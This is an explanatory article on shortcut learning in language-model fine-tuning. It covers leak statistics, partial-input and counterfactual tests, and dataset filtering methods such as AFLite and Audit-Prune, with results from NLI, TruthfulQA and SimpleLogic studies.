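# Shortcut learning in fine-tuning on worked solutions, and how training data are balanced and filtered against it

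## What a shortcut is and how one is found

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model does well in training by using a rule that fails outside the training data. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) defines shortcuts in about these terms. A language model trained on solved problems may learn the procedure, the sequence of operations that gives the right answer on every problem of a kind. It may instead learn a surface regularity, a feature of the examples' wording, length, format or composition that predicts the answer in one dataset without being a reason for it. A surface regularity that the model relies on in place of the procedure is a shortcut. The usual comparison is with Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching the questioner's posture to know when to stop tapping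 its hoof.

Most experiments on the subject use small or mid-sized models and narrow datasets. They show how training data shape learning, but they don't establish a limit on what the strongest systems can do. A general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts.

### Learning from worked solutions

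A worked solution pairs a problem with its answer, usually with the steps that lead there. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes an existing model and trains it further to reproduce such solutions token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey, write the quantity to minimise as

L(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, x) ]

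where x is the problem, y the given solution, and π_θ the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to the next token after reading the problem and the solution so far. The average E runs over the training set. Lowering L means making each token of the given solution more probable.

Yu and colleagues add that training on long solutions forces a model to learn how problems are actually solved and keeps it from exploiting surface correlations. The formula does not guarantee this. If the word "altogether" usually precedes a plus sign, a model can also lower L by making the plus sign more likely after that word, without analyzing who gave what to whom.

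The steps a model writes before its answer are called a chain of thought. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain that these steps help because a single pass through the network allows only a fixed depth of computation, whereas a model that writes down partial results can build on them for as many steps as the problem needs. Researchers still disagree about whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer.

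The form of reinforcement learning (RL) relevant here trains a model on its own attempts. A program checks each final answer, and training makes the attempts that pass more probable. An attempt that reaches the right answer by an unsound method still earns the full reward, so this check does not rule out shortcuts either. Developers often run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first and RL after it. Researchers disagree about whether SFT memorises while RL generalises.

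### Recall, shortcuts and contamination

People confuse several possible explanations for a suspiciously high test score. One is recall, which Nwadike and colleagues define as reproducing a previously observed token sequence almost exactly, an ability that typically withstands only small changes of wording. Another is contamination, which means that the test questions, or near copies of them, were in the training set. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. If a model given only "Jerica is" continues with "twice Louis' age", exactly as in the test item, it has very likely trained on that item.

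Recall improves a test score only when the test is contaminated, whereas a shortcut also works on questions that are new to every model, provided they share the regularity it relies on.

Contamination and shortcuts need different remedies. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examines reports that RL with random or even wrong rewards improved Qwen2.5 models on well-known mathematics tests but seldom improved Llama models. It attributes the discrepancy to test questions in Qwen2.5's pre-training data and proposes generating new arithmetic problems as an uncontaminated test. New questions remove contamination, but they can still contain a shortcut if their writers keep the habits that created it.

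Earlier work had found that models kept much of their accuracy on MNLI, a familiar dataset of sentence pairs, after researchers deleted all the nouns. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested whether the models were remembering the items by building 368 new pairs. They wrote some in MNLI's style and others under instructions that ruled out its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

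With nouns deleted, all eight language models kept more of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the cue-free pairs (37–57%). Deleting function words such as "not" and "never" instead reversed the order in all seven models tested this way. Recall cannot explain this pattern, because the pairs did not exist when the models were trained. Most of the new pairs had only one human annotator, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the difference. With nothing deleted, the models scored 93–98% on the cue-free pairs, so they could evidently draw the inference without a cue. A model's use of a cue therefore does not prove that it lacks the ability to draw the inference.

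### When a feature leaks the answer

Let Y be the right answer and Z some feature of the problem. Z leaks Y when

P(Y | Z) ≠ P(Y),

that is, when learning Z changes the odds of the answer. Take 200 invented word problems, each of which calls for either addition or subtraction.

| | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "altogether" | 90 | 10 |
| Does not contain it | 10 | 90 |

Half of the problems call for addition, so P(addition) = 0.5. Among problems containing "altogether", the probability is 0.9. Suppose a model adds when it finds "altogether", subtracts otherwise, and makes no arithmetic errors. It answers 90 + 90 = 180 of the 200 problems correctly, or 90%. It also scores about 90% on an in-distribution test, which is drawn from the same source, so the test does not reveal the shortcut.

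In another textbook, where "altogether" is equally common in both kinds of problem, the keyword rule gets half the problems right. In a book of trick questions, where addition is the right operation for only 10 of every 100 problems with the word and 90 of every 100 without it, the rule scores 10%. A model that has learned the procedure scores 100% on all three sets of problems. The keyword rule's score equals q, the share of problems in which the presence or absence of the keyword indicates the right operation, and q is a property of the dataset.

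Real models seldom use only the procedure or only the keyword rule. Suppose a model applies the procedure to a random half of the problems and the keyword rule to the rest. It scores 0.5 + 0.5q, or 95%, 75% and 55% on the three sets, so it appears to have nearly mastered the problems if it is tested only on the first.

Such tables can arise even when no one is careless. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) models a writer who starts from balanced material and discards examples that feel odd. If the writer discards a fraction r of the subtraction problems containing "altogether", the share of addition among the remaining problems with that word is 1/(2 − r). Discarding eight in nine gives a share of exactly 0.9. Collecting more problems from the same writer does not change the share.

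More data makes weak leaks easier to detect, for a statistician and presumably for a model. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues propose the test z = (p̂ − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n), where p̂ is the observed share, p₀ the share without any leak, and n the number of examples with the feature. If p₀ is 0.5, a word that goes with addition in 55 of 100 cases has z = 1, which is unremarkable. With 5,500 of 10,000 cases, the share is the same but z is 10.

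Gardner, Merrill and colleagues take the strict view that in a language-understanding task no single feature should carry information about the answer, so even the link between "amazing" and a favourable film review is spurious. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, disagree about that case because sentiment words express what the task measures. They also distinguish a leak in the data, where a feature carries information about the answer, from a model's reliance on that leak. They found ten leaking features in MNLI, edited each one out of examples without changing the right answer, and recorded how far the model's probability for the answer associated with that feature fell.

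BERT, an older, small language model, relied on nine of the ten features, and its relative RoBERTa relied on six. One feature with a very strong statistical link to the answer affected neither model. On film reviews, none of the sentiment words that could be tested had a significant effect. The edits often removed several features at once, so each measured effect is an upper bound on the effect of any single feature. The leak condition alone can identify possible shortcuts, but it takes an experiment on the model to show that the model uses one.

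### Three general tests

The partial-input test checks whether a model can answer problems with an essential part removed. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the steps: choose which part to keep, cut every training and test example down to it, train a new model from scratch on what remains, and test that model. Accuracy above chance reveals a surface regularity in the part that was kept. For example, if "altogether" always appears in the final question, a model given only final questions will pick the right operation in 90% of the invented problems, compared with 50% by chance.

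When a model that sees only part of the input fails, the dataset may still contain a shortcut. Feng and colleagues built a dataset of sentence pairs with one code word in each sentence. Every code word appeared equally often with every answer, so neither sentence alone predicted the answer, but the two code words together determined it. Real datasets contain milder versions of this pattern. On SNLI, another sentence-pair dataset, a model that saw only the second sentence of each pair reached 70.1% accuracy. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised accuracy to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples that had counted as hard.

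A partial-input model's success can also be misread. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports that models with access to the full input mostly succeeded on examples edited so that partial-input models fail. Capable models may also reconstruct the missing input. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models the options of multiple-choice items without the question. GPT-5 still got 55.7% on a set of school science questions. When the models guessed at the missing question in their written reasoning, the guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they got wrong.

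Other correct answers came from shortcuts. On a question about what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, a model that saw only the options correctly chose "car engine" because the other three belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer answered correctly.

A counterfactual pair consists of two nearly identical problems with different correct answers. One such pair is "Ana has 5 apples and Ben has 3. How many do they have altogether?" and "Ana and Ben have 5 apples altogether. Ana has 3. How many does Ben have?" The keyword rule adds both times, so it gets only the first right. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) score consistency, which gives credit only when a model answers every problem in a set correctly. On pairs like this one, the keyword rule has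 an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of zero. Their experts wrote such sets for ten existing datasets, and accuracy fell by as much as 25% from the original tests. They acknowledge that the sets can show that a model fails near a given problem but cannot confirm that it succeeds, because nobody can write every relevant variation.

A shifted test keeps the task but changes the source of the problems, as the second textbook did above. Nobody needs to guess the shortcut in advance, but the new source may share it. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) ranked models that find answers in a passage by their accuracy on various datasets, then compared those rankings with one based on how little the models relied on known shortcuts. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.70 for held-out questions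 from the training source, SQuAD, but 0.25 and 0.09 for two of the supposedly tougher outside datasets. A researcher choosing a robust model would therefore have done better with the ordinary test than with either of those two.

Their measure of reliance is simple and useful when someone already suspects a particular shortcut. They split the test into problems that the shortcut solves and problems that it does not. In the invented dataset, the keyword rule scores 180 out of 180 on the first part and 0 out of 20 on the second.

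A drop on a shifted test can also have other causes, such as harder arithmetic or unfamiliar vocabulary. Tsoy and Konstantinov rule these out by training the same image model on two versions of one dataset, one of which has a planted regularity: a small digit in the corner of each picture that nearly always matches the picture's category. They then test both trained models on clean pictures, so the difference in errors is due to the regularity. This method requires a clean version of the data, which is usually unavailable outside the laboratory.

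### Four places to intervene

The simplest remedy is to remove examples. Cutting the invented dataset to ten problems in each cell of the table eliminates the leak and leaves 40 of the 200 problems. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues object that discarding whole examples over one feature is wasteful, and that with an extreme leak the feature nearly vanishes from the training data. They also found that a subset of SNLI examples selected for ambiguity had far fewer leaking words than a random subset of the same size. Adversarial filtering automates the choice of which examples to discard.

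Balancing can instead keep every example and change how much each one counts. If each of the 20 exceptional problems counts nine times, all four cells weigh the same. But this repeats a few examples many times, and a model may memorize them.

Adding examples avoids that drawback but requires writing them. In the table, 80 subtraction problems with "altogether" and 80 addition problems without it would even out the counts. Counterfactual pairs can supply such examples, but if editors keep the keyword and reverse the answer every time, the edited problems taken alone have the opposite leak, with 10% addition instead of 90%. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues therefore advise changing the answer in about half of the edits. In a set of yes/no questions whose edits came close to that rate, almost all the leaks disappeared from the edited versions. In film reviews, where every edit reversed the verdict,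 the edited texts leaked about as much as the originals. Mixing originals and reversed copies in equal numbers also removes the old keyword's link to the answer, but any words that editors habitually use to reverse an answer can become new cues.

The remaining option is to leave the data unchanged and constrain the training. One method first trains a small model on only the suspect features, then gives less weight to every example that this model answers confidently. Other methods reweight individual tokens or penalise the fine-tuned model for moving far from its starting point. Yu and colleagues describe that penalty mainly as protection against forgetting, so its value against shortcuts needs separate evidence.

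Ravuru and Srivastava compared remedies and found that none was best on every task. For BERT on sentence pairs, combining the small-model method with reweighting raised accuracy by 12.6 points, to 65%, on a test designed to defeat word-overlap shortcuts. Retraining only the network's last layer on balanced groups did not produce a similar gain. For detecting toxic comments, however, last-layer retraining worked best, raising accuracy on the worst-performing group from 59% to 72%.

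## Sentence-pair datasets and the first filtering algorithms

The methods for finding and removing shortcuts come largely from research on sentence pairs. To create SNLI, released in 2015, researchers showed a photo caption to crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) and asked them to write three new sentences. One had to be definitely true given the caption, one possibly true and one definitely false. Researchers call these relations entailment, neutral and contradiction. They built MNLI (also known as MultiNLI) the same way, but took the first sentences from many kinds of text.

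Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs of only the second sentence in each pair. Although the relation between two sentences depends on both, the classifier chose the right one for 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs, and for 53.9% and 52.3% of the pairs in MNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most common answer gives 34–35%. Other datasets had the same problem. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) cites a study in which models given only the second sentence did better than always choosing the most common answer on six of ten datasets.

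Gururangan and colleagues call the responsible patterns annotation artefacts, meaning traces of how people wrote the examples. To find them, they ranked words by

PMI(word, answer) = log [ p(word, answer) / (p(word) p(answer)) ],

which is zero when word and answer are independent and positive when they occur together more often than that. In SNLI, "outdoors", "animal" and "instrument" pointed to entailment, "tall", "sad" and "favorite" to neutral, and "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" to contradiction.

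These words suggest how the crowd workers saved effort. Replacing "dog" with "animal" gives a sentence that must be true, and adding a description gives one that might be true. To write a false sentence, a worker could say that nobody was there or that everyone was asleep. Cats probably appear in false sentences because so many of the photos show dogs. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their sample entailment for "Two dogs are running through a field" was "There are animals outdoors". Sentence length also helped predict the label. The median neutral sentence had nine words, while 60% of entailed sentences had seven or fewer. Even the words that best predicted a label were rare, so the classifier must have combined many small regularities.

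Gururangan and colleagues then divided each test set into "easy" pairs, which the second-sentence classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on its hard ones. This gap probably overstates the model's reliance on artefacts, because ambiguous and mislabelled pairs also tend to be classed as hard.

### HANS: shortcuts that use both sentences

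*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test for three shortcuts, or "heuristics", that depend on comparing the two sentences.

| Heuristic | What it takes to follow from the first sentence | A pair on which it fails | BERT's accuracy on such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | "The doctors visited the lawyer." / "The lawyer visited the doctors." | 16% |
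| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The senator near the lawyer danced." / "The lawyer danced." | 4% |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 16% |

McCoy and colleagues had reason to suspect that models would learn these heuristics. MNLI's training set has 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence has a negation and the second doesn't, so a model could label them correctly by learning a second shortcut, that dropping a negation means contradiction, while keeping the first.

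HANS has ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, with 1,000 pairs generated from each template. BERT, trained on MNLI, scored 84% on the MNLI test. On HANS, where the only question is whether the second sentence follows from the first and chance is 50%, it scored 95–99% where the heuristics were right and 4–16% where they were wrong. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, but they did about equally well whether or not the second sentence followed, so the heuristics are unlikely to explain their errors.

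BERT does well on grammatical tests that require it to tell subjects from objects, yet it misclassified every HANS pair that swaps them. McCoy and colleagues therefore blame the training data more than the model. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, an increase of about 8%, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%.

BERT could have achieved that result by memorising the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some templates withheld. BERT did well on several of the withheld templates, but it scored zero on pairs such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", which it had always got right before the extra training data were added. Those data still contained passive sentences from which the second sentence did not follow, and BERT had apparently learned that nothing follows from a passive. On an outside set of comparisons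 ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), accuracy on pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### AFLite step by step

Adding HANS-like pairs works only for shortcuts that somebody has already identified. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, removes examples whose labels simple classifiers can predict easily, even if nobody has identified the shortcut. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a collection of common-sense problems, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tested it on SNLI and other datasets.

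1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a random tenth of the data, then set that tenth aside. Run each remaining example through the model once and store the values from its last layer before the output. This list of numbers is the example's embedding, and it stays fixed from here on.
2. Pick 50,000 examples at random and fit a linear classifier, which predicts the answer from a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. Use it to predict the answers of all the other examples. Do this 64 times with new random splits.
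3. Give each example a predictability score, the fraction of these held-out predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, but none that scores below 0.75.
5. Repeat from step 2 with what is left. Stop when fewer than 10,000 examples reach 0.75 or when the dataset has shrunk to a size chosen in advance.

About 495,000 examples remain in the first round. Each is held out about 58 times, so AFLite can remove it if at least 44 of the predictions are correct. This takes little compute because the embeddings are fixed, whereas an earlier form of adversarial filtering retrained the large model in every round.

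Suppose that the embeddings of the 200 invented word problems recorded only whether "altogether" was present. Nearly every linear classifier would learn the keyword rule, so the 180 problems that fit the rule would score near 1 and the 20 exceptions near 0. If AFLite removed a few problems at a time, it would continue until the four cells of the table were nearly equal and classifiers trained on different splits no longer agreed. About 40 problems would remain, much as if someone had balanced the data by hand, but AFLite would not need to be given the keyword.

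The repetition matters because a single round of deletion can create new artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues had pointed out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in entailed and neutral sentences, making it a clue to those answers. AFLite fits new classifiers after each deletion, so later rounds can respond to this. Le Bras and colleagues also tried a version with one model and one round of deletion. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the data filtered this way, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure, so the simpler version had left more of the predictable examples in place.

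They also tested AFLite on artificial data where they knew the right rule. Each point's class depended on its distance from a centre, which no linear classifier can learn from the coordinates, but 75% of the points also had planted features that revealed the class. In the version with the widest separation between the two classes, filtering lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, about chance. The accuracy of a classifier that could learn curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. AFLite had therefore removed most of the planted regularity and left the real task solvable.

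### What filtering did to accuracy

When Le Bras and colleagues filtered both the training and the test pairs of SNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. The smaller training set explains little of this drop, since RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on a random subset of the same size, 92,000 pairs. The accuracy of a RoBERTa model that saw only the second sentence of each pair fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. Second sentences may still give away some answers, but the filtered set also has many more neutral pairs than contradictions, so always guessing the most common answer would now be right more than a third of the time.

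A low score on a filtered test shows that the filter picked difficult pairs, not that filtered training data produce a better model. Shifted tests are more informative about the model. For those tests, Le Bras and colleagues filtered the training data more mildly, keeping 182,000 pairs. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in percent. The HANS rows cover only pairs on which the heuristic fails.

| Test | All 550,000 pairs | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
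|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| Stress test, word meaning and reasoning | 77.9 | 68.4 | 79.1 |
| Stress test, typing errors | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| Diagnostic set, world knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |

A model trained on the filtered third of the data did better on HANS than one trained on all of it, although its result on the constituent cases varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 15 points). Filtering made little difference on the other tests, and on world knowledge the random subset did best. Filtering helped less with images. A model trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, recognised 10.4% of the pictures in a deliberately difficult test, compared with 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for the full collection.

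AFLite also discards good examples. It removed the SNLI pair "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" and "A man smiles", which is correctly labeled as entailment and contains no trick. Gururangan and colleagues had warned that a model may need such pairs to learn, for instance, that a dog is an animal. Human accuracy fell from 88.1% on the original SNLI to 77.8% on the filtered version, and Le Bras and colleagues concede that the algorithm may remove genuinely easy examples. Ambiguous pairs could also account for part of the drop, since the filter keeps them because a classifier seldom predicts their labels reliably.

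The choice of embedding model affects which examples are removed. RoBERTa scored 78.9% on SNLI after filtering with an older, weaker model's embeddings, 71.4% after filtering with BERT's and 62.6% after filtering with its own. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, applied AFLite to test data with 18 different models as the filter and found that stronger ones lowered scores more. They also examined two datasets that people had written to make a particular model fail. That model's scores fell disproportionately, so such datasets are a poor way to rank it against other models. Fairness matters less when the filtered data are for training, but the filter still detects only regularities that a linear classifier can find in the chosen embedding.

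### Editing examples instead of deleting them

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, kept the original examples and paid crowd workers to write counterfactual versions of them. For each SNLI pair, workers edited the second sentence to fit each of the two other labels, then did the same with the first sentence, changing no more than necessary. For example, "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails "Students are indoors", and a worker changed the second sentence to "Students are on the soccer field" to get a contradiction. Other workers checked the labels.

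Each original pair therefore gained four variants. Three of the resulting five pairs have the same second sentence but different correct answers, so a model that ignores the first sentence receives conflicting feedback. A classifier given only the second sentence scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. After training on the same number of pairs, most of them edited, it scored 44.0%, compared with 34.7% for always guessing the most common answer.

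BERT improved most on the test pairs with an edited first sentence. It scored 44.6% on them after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs and 64.6% after training on the mixture of originals and edits. Training on 500,000 ordinary pairs raised its score to only 54.3%. On SNLI's original test, BERT scored lower after training on the mixture (73.5%) than after training on the same number of ordinary pairs (77.8%).

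The same workers wrote the edited training and test pairs under the same instructions, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with their style. Kaushik and colleagues have better evidence from film reviews, for which they collected edits in the same way. They trained one BERT model on 3,400 ordinary reviews and another on 3,400 reviews, half of them edited, then tested both on texts from other sources. The edits raised accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

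The main obstacle is cost. Workers received 65 cents per edit and 15 cents per check, and the whole project cost $10,778. At four edits per pair, extending it to all of SNLI would cost about $1.4 million before any checking. A program can produce such pairs for some logic problems, but not for ordinary prose about people in photographs.

### Testing one feature at a time

*Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) turned the z-test of Gardner, Merrill and colleagues into a filter. It first listed features that should not predict the answer: single words and word pairs, the length of the second sentence (alone and relative to the first), the overlap between the two sentences, and the prediction of a BERT model given only the second sentence. With three possible answers, the expected share p₀ is 1/3, so a word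 has a z of about 3.5 if 50 of the 100 sentences containing it are contradictions.

The filter builds a new dataset in batches. Before each batch, it computes z for every feature and answer in the data accepted so far and lists the features with the highest values for each answer. It then rejects any new example that has a feature listed for its own answer. If "nobody" has become too closely associated with contradiction, the filter rejects further contradictions containing "nobody" but can still accept entailed sentences with the word, which weaken the association. Unlike AFLite, this method lets a person see why an example was rejected, but it does not filter out regularities that are missing from the list.

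To avoid ending up with too little data, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early text-generating model, to write new sentence pairs. It reproduced the artefacts of its training data so closely that the filter would have rejected about 85% of its SNLI-style output. They trained it further to make the words behind these artefacts less probable, and filtered again. Adding generated pairs without filtering them would have strengthened the original artefacts.

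In one version they filtered the original SNLI first and then added only generated pairs that kept the combined set balanced, which gave about 928,000 pairs. Training on these lowered BERT's accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test from 90.5% to 88.1% but raised it on the hard pairs from 80.3% to 82.8%. The same treatment of MNLI raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 54.4% to 67.7%. These HANS figures cover all its pairs, so always answering "follows" would score 50%, and they are not comparable with those in the AFLite table. Stronger models benefited less. Averaged over five tests, the smaller version of RoBERTa gained 2.3 points and the larger version, which started from higher scores, gained 1.2.

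### Auditing tests of truthfulness and biology

Similar artefacts turn up in current tests of language models. TruthfulQA is a widely used test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and its latest version pairs each of 790 questions with one true and one false answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, described every answer by six surface features: the number of negations, whether it opens with a negation, the share of hedging words, the number of words, the average word length and the share of distinct words. A simple classifier given only these features, without the question, identified the true answer with 68.9% accuracy. Without the negation count, its accuracy was 62.5%.

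As Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, negation is not always a flaw in this test, because "no" is often the proper reply to a question about a misconception. Leaks in other datasets are harder to defend. In HaluEval QA, which asks models to recognise fabricated answers, the fabricated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. A classifier using the same six features separated them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.973. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 means no leak.

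Their repair, Audit-Prune, gives each pair i the score

bᵢ = Σ_f |β_f| · |Δz_{i,f}| · 1{Δz_{i,f} · Δz̄_f > 0}.

Here Δz_{i,f} is the difference between the true and false answers of pair i on feature f, in standard deviations, Δz̄_f is the corresponding difference between the averages for all true and all false answers, and β_f is the weight that the classifier gives the feature. The last factor is 1 if the pair's difference has the same sign as the average difference, and 0 otherwise. A pair whose true answer has three more negations than its false answer therefore gets a high score. The algorithm removes the highest-scoring pair, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUC is at most 0.53. It then puts back any removed pair that doesn't push the AUC above that limit.

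Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs and lowered the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. At the same size, the AUC was 0.603 after AFLite and 0.528 after Audit-Prune, but this comparison favours Audit-Prune because it was designed to lower this AUC.

In a more demanding test, Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on embeddings from nine language models, using either the full or the repaired TruthfulQA. They tested them on 131 new questions whose false answers had the negations, hedges and length typical of true ones. Five of the nine did significantly better after training on the repaired data, and none did significantly worse. The accuracy of the Llama-3.2-3B classifier rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. On 131 questions with naturally written answers, the repair made no significant difference to any of the nine. An AUC near 0.5 rules out only leaks that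 the six-feature classifier can detect.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, dealt with guessable questions for a different reason. They removed texts about potentially dangerous biology from pre-training data and wanted to measure what the resulting models did not know. They used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option biology questions that serves as a stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of them right. Three existing language models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%, and all three were right on 405 questions, or 31.81%. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions and kept the other 868, much as some developers of video tests drop questions that a text-only model can answer.

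Their results suggest that many of the 405 questions did measure knowledge. A model trained on unfiltered data scored 73.3% on the 405, and one trained with the strictest filter scored 49.1%. If option length were the only clue, the two should have scored about the same. On the remaining 868 questions they scored 43.2% and 34.7%, a much smaller gap. A model that knows biology can sometimes recognise the one true statement among four without reading the question. A filter that removes items answerable from the options alone therefore removes these items along with those that length or style gives away.

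## Logic problems whose size gives away the answer

Most artefacts in sentence-pair datasets come from people's habits, but logic puzzles that a program generates at random can also contain strong surface regularities. Zhang, Li and colleagues showed this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), where BERT learned the regularities in their puzzles even though it has the capacity to carry out the correct procedure exactly.

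### SimpleLogic

SimpleLogic is a class of puzzles that describe a person named Alice with adjectives. Each puzzle has some facts ("Alice is frail"), some if-then rules with one to three conditions each, and one adjective as the query. The answer is True if the facts and rules prove the query, and False otherwise. The ordinary meanings of the adjectives do not affect the answer. A puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150 and has at most four rules per adjective.

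Here is a small puzzle, cut down from one of their examples with 36 rules:

- Fact: Alice is frail.
- If frail, then helpless.
- If helpless, then impatient.
- If impatient, then long.
- If frail and long and fancy, then disgusted.
- If disgusted, then fancy.
- Query: Is Alice disgusted?

Forward chaining solves such puzzles by applying every rule whose conditions all hold, adding the conclusions to the facts, and repeating until the query appears or a pass adds nothing new. Here the first pass adds "helpless", the second "impatient" and the third "long". A fourth pass adds nothing, because "disgusted" requires "fancy" and "fancy" requires "disgusted", so the answer is False. If the query were "long", the answer would be True and the puzzle's depth, the number of successive steps in the shortest proof, would be 3. Depths in the dataset range from 0 to 6.

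Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT can represent this procedure by setting its parameters by hand. The first layer encodes each rule as three conditions and a conclusion, each with an identifying code for its adjective and a truth value. Rules with fewer conditions get dummy conditions that are always true. In each later layer, the attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in a text, matches every condition with conclusions that have the same code and copies their truth values. A condition that already holds receives a value between 0.8 and 1, and any other condition a value between 0 and 0.2. If s is the sum of a rule's three values, the layer then sets the truth value of the conclusion to

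10 [ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)],

where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. When all three conditions hold, s is at least 2.4 and the result is exactly 1. When at least one fails, s is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. Each layer therefore performs one pass of forward chaining. A network with n layers can manage n − 2 passes, which makes ten for the standard twelve-layer BERT, and the version with hand-set parameters solved every puzzle.

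### Two generators and a paradox

The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. To test whether it does, Zhang and colleagues needed a varied set of puzzles. Over 99.99% of all possible puzzles have the maximum 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so a uniform sample would not have been varied, and they wrote two generators instead.

The rule-first generator sets how many adjectives, facts and rules a puzzle will have, fills them in at random, selects a query and computes the answer by forward chaining. The label-first generator first marks each adjective true or false and arranges the adjectives in layers. For each adjective above the bottom layer, it writes a rule whose conditions come from the layer below and have the same mark as that adjective. It then adds random rules, rejecting any that would prove an adjective marked false, and uses the true adjectives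 in the bottom layer as the facts. Either generator can produce any SimpleLogic puzzle, but with very different probabilities.

They drew 80,000 puzzles per depth from each generator and fine-tuned BERT on part of them. The table shows BERT's accuracy, in percent, on the held-out puzzles. The third variant is a label-first generator modified to create more alternative routes to a proof.

| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
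|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Third variant | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 57.3% when only the puzzle generator changed, so the model had not learned forward chaining, which gives the right answer whichever generator is used. Even after training on both generators, a small change to one of them still lowered accuracy at depth 6 to 55.2%.

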